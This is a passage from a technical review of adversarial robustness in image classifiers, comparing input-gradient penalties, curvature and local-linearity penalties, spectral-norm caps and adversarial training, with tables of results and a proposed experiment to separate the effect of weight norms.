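Penalties on the input gradient have also worked on large images. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* reports training robust ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, about 50% longer than ordinary training takes. It describes the results as competitive with adversarial training.

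The strongest evidence comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who tested robustness with AutoAttack and compared their method with a recent adversarial training recipe. They trained a Swin-B vision transformer, starting from weights already trained on ImageNet. Their loss is the cross-entropy on clean images plus a multiple of the ℓ1 norm of its input gradient, the penalty that matches an ℓ∞ attack to first order. Their method uses no perturbed images during training. Adversarial training used three-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

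| ℓ∞ budget at test time | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 77.8% | 77.2% | – |
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% | 99% |
| 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% | 98% |
| 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% | 92% |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that adversarial training might have done better at the two smaller budgets if it had used a smaller budget during training. A stronger penalty reduced the gap at 4/255 from 4.5 points to 3.6, but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

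The gap widens as the attack budget grows, as expected from the first-order argument. The penalty controls the slope of the loss at the clean image, while adversarial training also accounts for how that slope changes farther away. Under 100-step PGD, the penalised network's accuracy stayed within 10 points of the adversarially trained network's at every budget up to 32/255, where both were close to zero.

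The penalty needed 5 passes through the network per batch, compared with 8 for three-step adversarial training and 2 for ordinary training. Measured training time was 37% lower than with adversarial training. By the same count, one-step adversarial training needs only 4 passes, so the saving depends on how many attack steps the penalty replaces. But one-step training can fail unless it adds random noise before computing the attack, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that their penalty worked without the noise.

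### Why the activation function matters

Earlier studies had found input-gradient penalties much less effective than adversarial training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to ReLU. They replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with a smooth activation, either GeLU or SiLU, and briefly retrained it. They then trained each version with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

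| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

With either smooth activation, the penalty recovered 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, the same share as on the transformer. With ReLU, it recovered 22%, and clean accuracy collapsed.

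This is probably because, as noted earlier, the penalty's gradient does not directly push a ReLU to switch off. Softplus is a smooth approximation of ReLU whose slope rises from 0 to 1. At an input of 0 its slope is 0.50, and lowering the bias by 0.4 reduces it to 0.40. With softplus, gradient descent can therefore reduce the network's sensitivity by changing the biases as well as the weights.

Roth and colleagues' data-dependent penalty succeeded with ReLU networks, which seems to contradict this result. It possibly succeeded because it compares the outputs at two inputs some distance apart. The second input can lie in another linear region, where different ReLUs are active, so the training signal includes some of the effects of ReLUs switching on or off. Adversarial training also includes such effects because it trains on the perturbed input.

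Smooth activations can help adversarial training too. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) found that replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation improved robustness without reducing accuracy or requiring more computation. On ResNet-50, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that switching to a smooth activation added 1 to 2 points for adversarial training and about 23 for the gradient penalty. A fair comparison therefore uses the same activation for both methods, as theirs does.

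Even with smooth activations, training with the penalty failed when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate. They suggest this may be another reason earlier studies had less success.

### Is the gradient's size the whole effect?

Adversarial training greatly reduces the input gradient. On three publicly available pairs of ImageNet networks with the same architecture, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was 53 to 104 times smaller in the adversarially trained network. For the robust Swin-B, the average was 11 on images where ten-step PGD failed and 76 on images where it succeeded. Part of the gap between 11 and 76 could reflect confidence, since the loss gradient is small whenever the network is confident and correct.

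The penalty and adversarial training still produced different networks. The adversarially trained Swin-B had large gradients on most of the clean images it misclassified, while the penalised network had small gradients on many of them. A penalty on the loss gradient applies to every image, including misclassified ones. To first order, adversarial training also penalises the gradient, so this difference must come from its larger perturbations or from other details of training.

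Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty on the gradient's direction instead of its size. The input gradient tends to be largest along an image's edges in robust networks, and in flat areas in ordinary ones. They therefore rewarded the network when the gradient of a class score resembled a map of the image's edges. A Swin-B trained this way reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, about 62% of what adversarial training achieved, and 76.8% clean accuracy. The objective didn't require the gradient to become smaller, though it may have done so as a side effect.

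## What does the norm effect leave unexplained?

The operator norm of the Jacobian at a training point measures the network's sensitivity to very small changes in that input. Robust accuracy also depends on the network's curvature, which affects how it behaves farther from that point, on the size of its margins, and on whether its behaviour carries over to new images. Curvature and margins are hard to separate from the norm, but the norm explains much less about whether the behaviour carries over.

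### When curvature matters as much as slope

To second order, the loss at an attacked input is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, and suppose that it is positive. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε then raises this approximation by at most ε‖g‖₂ + ½ε²ν, and reaches that limit when g points in the direction of greatest curvature. The two terms are equal when ν = 2‖g‖₂/ε. With a budget of 0.1, that means a curvature of 20 if the gradient has length 1, but only 1 if it has length 0.05.

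Part of this curvature comes from the cross-entropy. Inside a linear region, the logits are an affine function of the input, so the Hessian of the loss depends only on the Jacobian and the predicted probabilities. The next table uses the earlier two-class model with Jacobian A, a probability of 0.8 for the correct class and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

| | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope term | 0.102 | 0.000005 |
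| Curvature term | 0.021 | 0.000012 |
| Actual rise in the loss | 0.125 | 0.000155 |

For the more confident model, curvature matters more than slope, and the two terms together still miss most of the rise.

The rest of the curvature comes from changes in the Jacobian between linear regions, which a penalty on the Jacobian at the training point cannot measure. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, accounted for these changes by comparing input gradients at points a finite distance apart.

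They also derived bounds on the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that raises the loss by a given amount c, assuming that the second-order approximation holds. When g points in the direction of greatest curvature, the bounds meet at

(‖g‖₂/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1).

With a gradient of length 1 and c = 1, the distance is 1 when the curvature ν is 0, 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.25 when ν is 24. Two networks with the same gradient length at an image can therefore differ fourfold in robustness. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. The bounds are therefore fairly tight for the fine-tuned network.

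Fine-tuning also greatly reduced the curvature itself. One sign of this is that extra attack steps became much less effective. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, switching from a one-step attack to 20-step PGD lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 38.0% to 0.2%, but lowered the fine-tuned network's only from 61.0% to 56.9%. Extra steps add little on a nearly linear loss because the first gradient already points in almost the best direction.

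### Penalties on curvature

To test whether low curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised the change in the input gradient over a short distance. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their method, CURE, reached 36.3% accuracy on a ResNet-18 and 41.4% on a wide residual network. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8%.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) measured how far the loss departs from linear, without assuming that it is quadratic. Their measure, γ, is the largest gap anywhere in the allowed ball between the actual loss and its linear approximation at the clean input. An attack can raise the loss by at most γ plus the slope term, which is the largest change the linear approximation predicts within the ball. They penalised both terms, using a short gradient search for the point with the largest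 gap.

The table gives their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All four networks used softplus activations. The strongest attack targets each wrong class in turn and counts as successful if any of these attempts succeeds.

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
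| Local linearity penalty | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Networks trained with the local linearity penalty were more accurate than adversarially trained ones under the strongest attack but less accurate under the weak one. On ImageNet, training with the penalty was five times faster than adversarial training and reached 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, though Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images. It still requires a search for a perturbed input at every training step, but the search takes fewer attack steps.

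A penalty on γ alone also limits the slope. If the loss is low at x and nearly linear across the ball, a steep slope would take it below zero on one side, which is impossible for cross-entropy. Therefore ε‖g‖\* ≤ L(x) + γ. Qin and colleagues found that penalising γ alone could work, but adding the slope term helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

These results weaken the claim that the Jacobian's norm at the training points is enough to explain robustness. They are compatible with a broader norm-based explanation that considers sensitivity throughout the ball of allowed perturbations, since a small Jacobian at a training point and low curvature around it together keep the local Lipschitz constant small.

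*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a global curvature penalty that does not depend on the data. It penalises an upper bound on the network's curvature over all inputs. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, this bound is a sum with one term per layer.

### Sharpness in the weights

Input curvature describes how the loss changes with the image. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights, so it describes how the loss changes when they change. Gradient descent with step size η normally lowers the loss steadily only while the sharpness is below 2/η.

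Feng and Paudice compared sharpness during ordinary and adversarial training of a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Each training step used the whole training set and a squared-error loss. In ordinary training, the sharpness usually rose and then oscillated around 2/η, as earlier work had found. In adversarial training it also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Small random perturbations did not produce this downward trend, so the fact that the training images keep changing does not explain it.

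They prove a similar result for a model with two weights, f(z) = b(a + z), and one training example with input 0 and target 0. With a suitable start and a small step size η, ordinary training ends with a sharpness close to 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01. Adversarial training drives b to zero and ends with a sharpness of (|a| + ε)², which is 0.04 if a and ε are both 0.1. Since b is also the model's slope with respect to its input, adversarial training removes all sensitivity to the input as well. A real classifier cannot remove all of its sensitivity, because its output has to depend on the input.

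Sharpness can also change while the network's function stays the same. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and has to return 1 for the input 1. Both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 fit perfectly and compute the same function. For half the squared error, the sharpness is a² + b², so it is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The downward trend is therefore not evidence that the network became less sensitive to its input. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) examines how the scale of the weights affects its measures of flatness, which describe how little the loss changes when the weights change.

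### Margins and confidence

A network is robust only if its margins are large relative to its sensitivity. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) estimates this ratio for individual images, using an upper bound L on the local Lipschitz constant within a chosen distance of each image. It cannot guarantee robustness beyond that distance. In the earlier example, a margin of 3 and L = 2 gave a radius of 1.06, but if that L held only within a distance of 0.5, the guaranteed radius would be 0.5.

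Adversarial training lowers margins as well as sensitivity. Wen and colleagues trained ResNet-56 networks with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and found that margins became more concentrated around zero as the budget grew. In their account, the narrower spread of singular values in most layers makes the network respond more evenly to all changes in its input, including the differences between images of different classes. These images therefore end up closer together in the network's output and closer to the decision boundary.

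The smoothing can be measured by how much an attack raises the test loss. With an attack budget of 4/255, the average rise on CIFAR-10 was 0.134 for the network trained with the smallest budget and 0.089 for the one trained with the largest. But clean accuracy fell, because more images were slightly on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The clean test loss could still improve, since the network was less confident in its mistakes.

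An image becomes more robust if the network's sensitivity, L, falls by a larger factor than the image's margin. Suppose training reduces L from 2 to 0.25. If an image's margin falls from 3 to 1, its certified radius rises from 1.06 to 2.83. If the margin falls to 0.2 instead, the radius falls to 0.57, even though the network is eight times less sensitive. Wen and colleagues report margins and singular values separately, so their results do not show how the ratio of margin to sensitivity changed for individual images.

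Wen and colleagues' theory does not predict the pattern they found either. It bounds the gap between training and test loss using a lower limit on the margins, so smaller margins give a weaker bound. In their experiments, however, the networks with smaller margins had smaller gaps. They suggest that the bound may be loose.

### Does adversarial training change the features?

A rival explanation is that adversarial training changes which features a network uses. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that ordinary networks rely partly on features that predict the label well, even though a small perturbation can reverse them. Adversarial training makes such features useless, so the network has to rely on others.

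In a linear model, a change in which features the model uses can be the same change that the norm account describes. Suppose a large feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images, while a small feature is +0.05 or −0.05 and always matches. A classifier that uses only the small feature has a clean accuracy of 100%, but an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 can reverse every prediction. A classifier that uses only the large feature has a clean and robust accuracy of 90%. To get a margin of 1 when the feature matches the label, a classifier needs a weight of 20 on the small feature but only 1 on the large one. A penalty on the norm therefore also discourages the use of small features.

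The norm cannot explain why one classifier is more robust than another when they use different features that require the same sensitivity. Suppose two features each take the value +1 or −1 and match every training label, but on new images one matches the label 90% of the time and the other 60%. A classifier that uses the first feature has the same norm and the same training margins as one that uses the second, but its robust test accuracy is 90% rather than 60%.

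Real networks probably show both effects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' edge-based training, described earlier, partly succeeded, which suggests that robustness depends on what a network is sensitive to as well as how sensitive it is.

### How norm bounds extend to new images

Robust accuracy is often close to 100% on training images but far lower on test images. Norm-based generalisation bounds limit this gap. Farnia and colleagues used the PAC-Bayes method to derive such a bound from the amount of random noise that can be added to the weights. The most noise allowed is the amount at which, in at least half of the random draws, no logit changes by more than a quarter of a chosen margin γ. If the weights tolerate a lot of noise relative to their size, they cannot store much detail about the training set, so the gap must be small. Small spectral norms help because each layer then amplifies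 the noise from earlier layers less.

For n training images and inputs of length at most B, the resulting limit on the gap grows roughly as

(B + ε)/(γ√n) · ∏‖Wᵢ‖ · √(Σ ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²),

apart from factors for the network's depth and width. Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is a layer's spectral norm and ‖Wᵢ‖_F its Frobenius norm. Only the size of the norms relative to the margin matters. In a five-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies both the product of the norms and the margins by 32, so the bound stays the same.

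Farnia and colleagues' own bound has an extra factor, because changing the weights also changes the attack. For a one-step attack, the factor is

1 + (ε/κ) · ∏‖Wᵢ‖ · (‖W₁‖ + ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ + …),

where κ is a lower limit on the length of the loss gradient. If ε = κ and all five layers have a spectral norm of 2, the factor is 1,985. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, set this bound beside a later one by Xiao and colleagues that removes the factor. They then add the correlations between weights to the bound and use them to design a new penalty for adversarial training.

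Adding an attack barely changes the tighter bound. In Farnia and colleagues' experiments, ε was 5% of the average input length, so B + ε is at most 5% larger than B. But for one network, AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy was 21 percentage points in ordinary training and 49 points under an ℓ2 attack after adversarial training. Either adversarial training raises the norms relative to the margins, or the bound leaves out much of what causes the larger gap.

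### Adding a norm limit to adversarial training

Farnia and colleagues tested what the bound implies in practice by capping each layer's spectral norm during adversarial training. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, all with the same type of attack in training and testing.

| Network and attack | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy with cap | Test accuracy with cap |
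|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, none | 100% | 79% | 100% | 79% |
| AlexNet, ℓ2 PGD | 99% | 50% | 92% | 62% |
| AlexNet, ℓ∞ PGD | 99% | 44% | 86% | 54% |
| Inception, ℓ∞ PGD | 98% | 48% | 62% | 56% |
| ResNet, ℓ2 PGD | 99% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| ResNet, ℓ∞ PGD | 98% | 44% | 72% | 53% |

An explicit cap on the weight norms added 6 to 12 points to robust test accuracy but did not change AlexNet's clean accuracy in ordinary training. If adversarial training already kept the norms small enough, the cap should have added little. Adversarial training also did little to stop AlexNet from memorising random labels, whereas the cap made memorising them much harder.

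Other regularisers also improved robustness, though less than the cap on spectral norms. In a separate comparison on AlexNet with ℓ2 attacks, robust validation accuracy was 48% without a regulariser, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the cap. The cap had to apply to the whole convolution. When Farnia and colleagues instead limited the reshaped kernels to a norm of 1.6, the convolutions reached norms of 7.7 and 7.5, and accuracy was only 55%.

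The cap alone made AlexNet more robust than ordinary training did, but less robust than adversarial training. The attacks had 15 steps, so AutoAttack might give lower robustness figures for all the networks. The cap affected the theoretical bound much more than it affected accuracy. For adversarially trained AlexNet networks, it tightened the bound by a factor of about 100,000.

### The price of the wrong norm

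The best norm to limit depends on the data as well as the attack. For linear models, Tsilivis and colleagues analyse how an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε adds to a bound on the robust generalisation gap. With n training examples and d features, the added term is proportional to

- ε‖w‖₁/√n if training limits the ℓ1 norm
- ε√d · ‖w‖₂/√n if training limits the ℓ2 norm,

where w is the weight vector of a classifier that labels all the data robustly. Suppose there are 512 features. If w has four weights of 1 and the rest are zero, its ℓ1 norm is 4 and √d times its ℓ2 norm is about 45, so choosing the ℓ2 norm makes the term 11 times larger. If all the weights are 1, both quantities are 512 and the choice makes no difference to this term. When the inputs are sparse and w is dense, the full bound favours the ℓ2 norm even though the attack is ℓ∞.

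Gradient descent favours a small ℓ2 norm, so it can produce a classifier that withstands every attack on the training data but generalises poorly. Tsilivis and colleagues call this the price of implicit bias. In simulations with dense inputs and a dense w, coordinate descent and gradient descent generalised about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, their generalisation gaps differed by more than 20 points. The bounds had not predicted such a large difference for dense data.

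Changing the architecture can remove this gap in robust generalisation. If each weight is a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², the model can represent the same functions, but the smallest possible sum of all the uᵢ² and vᵢ² is ‖w‖₁. Favouring small ℓ2 norms in u and v therefore favours a small ℓ1 norm in w. Gradient descent on this model generalised much better under ℓ∞ attacks. The gap also disappears at the largest perturbation size that still allows the classes to be separated, because every choice of norm then leads to the same classifier.

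The results for neural networks are harder to interpret. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten 2s from 7s, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent was 4.1 percentage points more accurate on attacked test images. Gradient descent did better in convolutional networks. The optimiser therefore affects robust generalisation, but there is no rule for choosing one for a deep network.

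### Robust overfitting

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds that robust overfitting is more severe at larger budgets. If adversarial training works through an implicit norm penalty, overfitting should instead decrease, because a larger budget should mean a stronger penalty. The paper attributes the effect to the features that the network uses for different classes.

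*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes robust overfitting to memorised noise. It divides the training images into a learnable set and an "unlearnable" set, which the network can supposedly fit only by memorising noise. Shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images did not visibly change the course of robust test accuracy, and the network still reached almost 100% robust training accuracy on them. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images severely damaged generalisation. Larger budgets cause more overfitting, perhaps because they make more images unlearnable in this sense.

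A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent this kind of memorisation. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves this for squared loss with noisy targets. If the clean training loss is R and the Lipschitz constant is L, the robust training loss is at most (√R + Lε)², while the robust test loss is at least the noise variance. With R = 0.04, Lε = 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the robust training loss is at most 0.09 and the robust test loss is at least 0.25, so low sensitivity guarantees a gap of at least 0.16.

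A network must be somewhat sensitive to its input to fit noisy targets. More and colleagues cite a result that the Lipschitz constant must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d) for n examples in d dimensions. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is only 1.004. The requirement may be stricter in practice, because natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

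Curvature and the choice of optimiser may also affect robust overfitting. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent it, whereas earlier work had found that standard regularisers do not. In Tsilivis and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, gradient descent overfitted but sign descent did not. They suggest that the optimiser's implicit bias may take effect only late in training, when robust overfitting appears.

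Catastrophic overfitting is a more sudden failure of single-step adversarial training, in which the network loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) finds that an ℓ2 penalty does not prevent it, and that weight clipping helps only partly and can fail at any point. Local nonlinearity is a more likely cause. Qin and colleagues' measure of it, γ, was around 10 after training with one or two attack steps and around 0.1 with four or more.

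None of these experiments tracks weight norms or Jacobian norms at test points while robust accuracy falls, so the most direct test of the norm account is still missing. Xiao and colleagues found larger gaps in networks with larger weight norms, but they compared different networks rather than one network at successive stages of training.

Measuring the Jacobian and the margin at the same test images throughout training would help separate the explanations. If the Jacobian's norm rose relative to the margin at test images but not at training images, the network's low sensitivity would have failed to generalise. If the ratio stayed the same while more clean test images were misclassified, a change in features would be more likely. Weight norms are the same for training and test images, so they could not distinguish these cases alone.

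### How to measure the norm's share

A decisive experiment would vary the norms and the training method separately. Researchers would train one network ordinarily and one adversarially, and record the norm of every layer. They would then train two more networks, one ordinarily with the adversarial network's norms and one adversarially with the ordinary network's norms, and compare the robust accuracy of all four under AutoAttack.

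| Training | Norms from ordinary training | Norms from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a | b |
| Adversarial | c | d |

Suppose a network's accuracy under attack is a after ordinary training and d after adversarial training, so the total benefit is d − a. Suppose also that it is b after ordinary training with the norms set to those from adversarial training, and c after adversarial training with the norms held at their ordinary values. The share of the benefit due to the norms is then (b − a)/(d − a) when measured in ordinary training and (d − c)/(d − a) when measured in adversarial training. If a, b, c and d are 0%, 10%, 20% and 50%, these shares are 20% and 60%, which would mean that the norms matter mainly in combination with attacked training images. If adversarial training raises the norms, as Liang and Huang found, b could even be lower than a.

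Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Farnia and colleagues trained networks with a norm cap, with adversarial training, and with both, but they chose the caps for accuracy and did not match the norms. Wen and colleagues capped the spectral norms of adversarially trained ResNet-56 networks at several levels. As the perturbation budget increased, the gap between training and test error grew under looser caps and shrank under the strictest ones. They did not include an ordinarily trained network with matching norms, and a cap alone does not ensure a match because it sets only an upper limit. Roth and colleagues matched clean accuracy instead of norms when they tested their data-dependent penalty.

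The networks should have no normalisation layers, because of Soleymani and Daneshmand's theorem and the clipping results described earlier. The experiment should use the same architecture, learning rate and weight decay throughout, control the norms of the full convolutions, and repeat each run with several random seeds. The margins should also match, because rescaling the last layer changes its norm without changing any prediction.

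The same design is less informative for the Jacobian. If a two-class network is linear throughout the ball of allowed perturbations, the distance to the decision boundary equals the margin divided by the dual norm of the difference between the Jacobian's two rows. Fixing the margin and this norm at an image therefore fixes the network's robustness there, whatever the training method. A useful version would match the two quantities only at the training images and then compare robust accuracy on test images.
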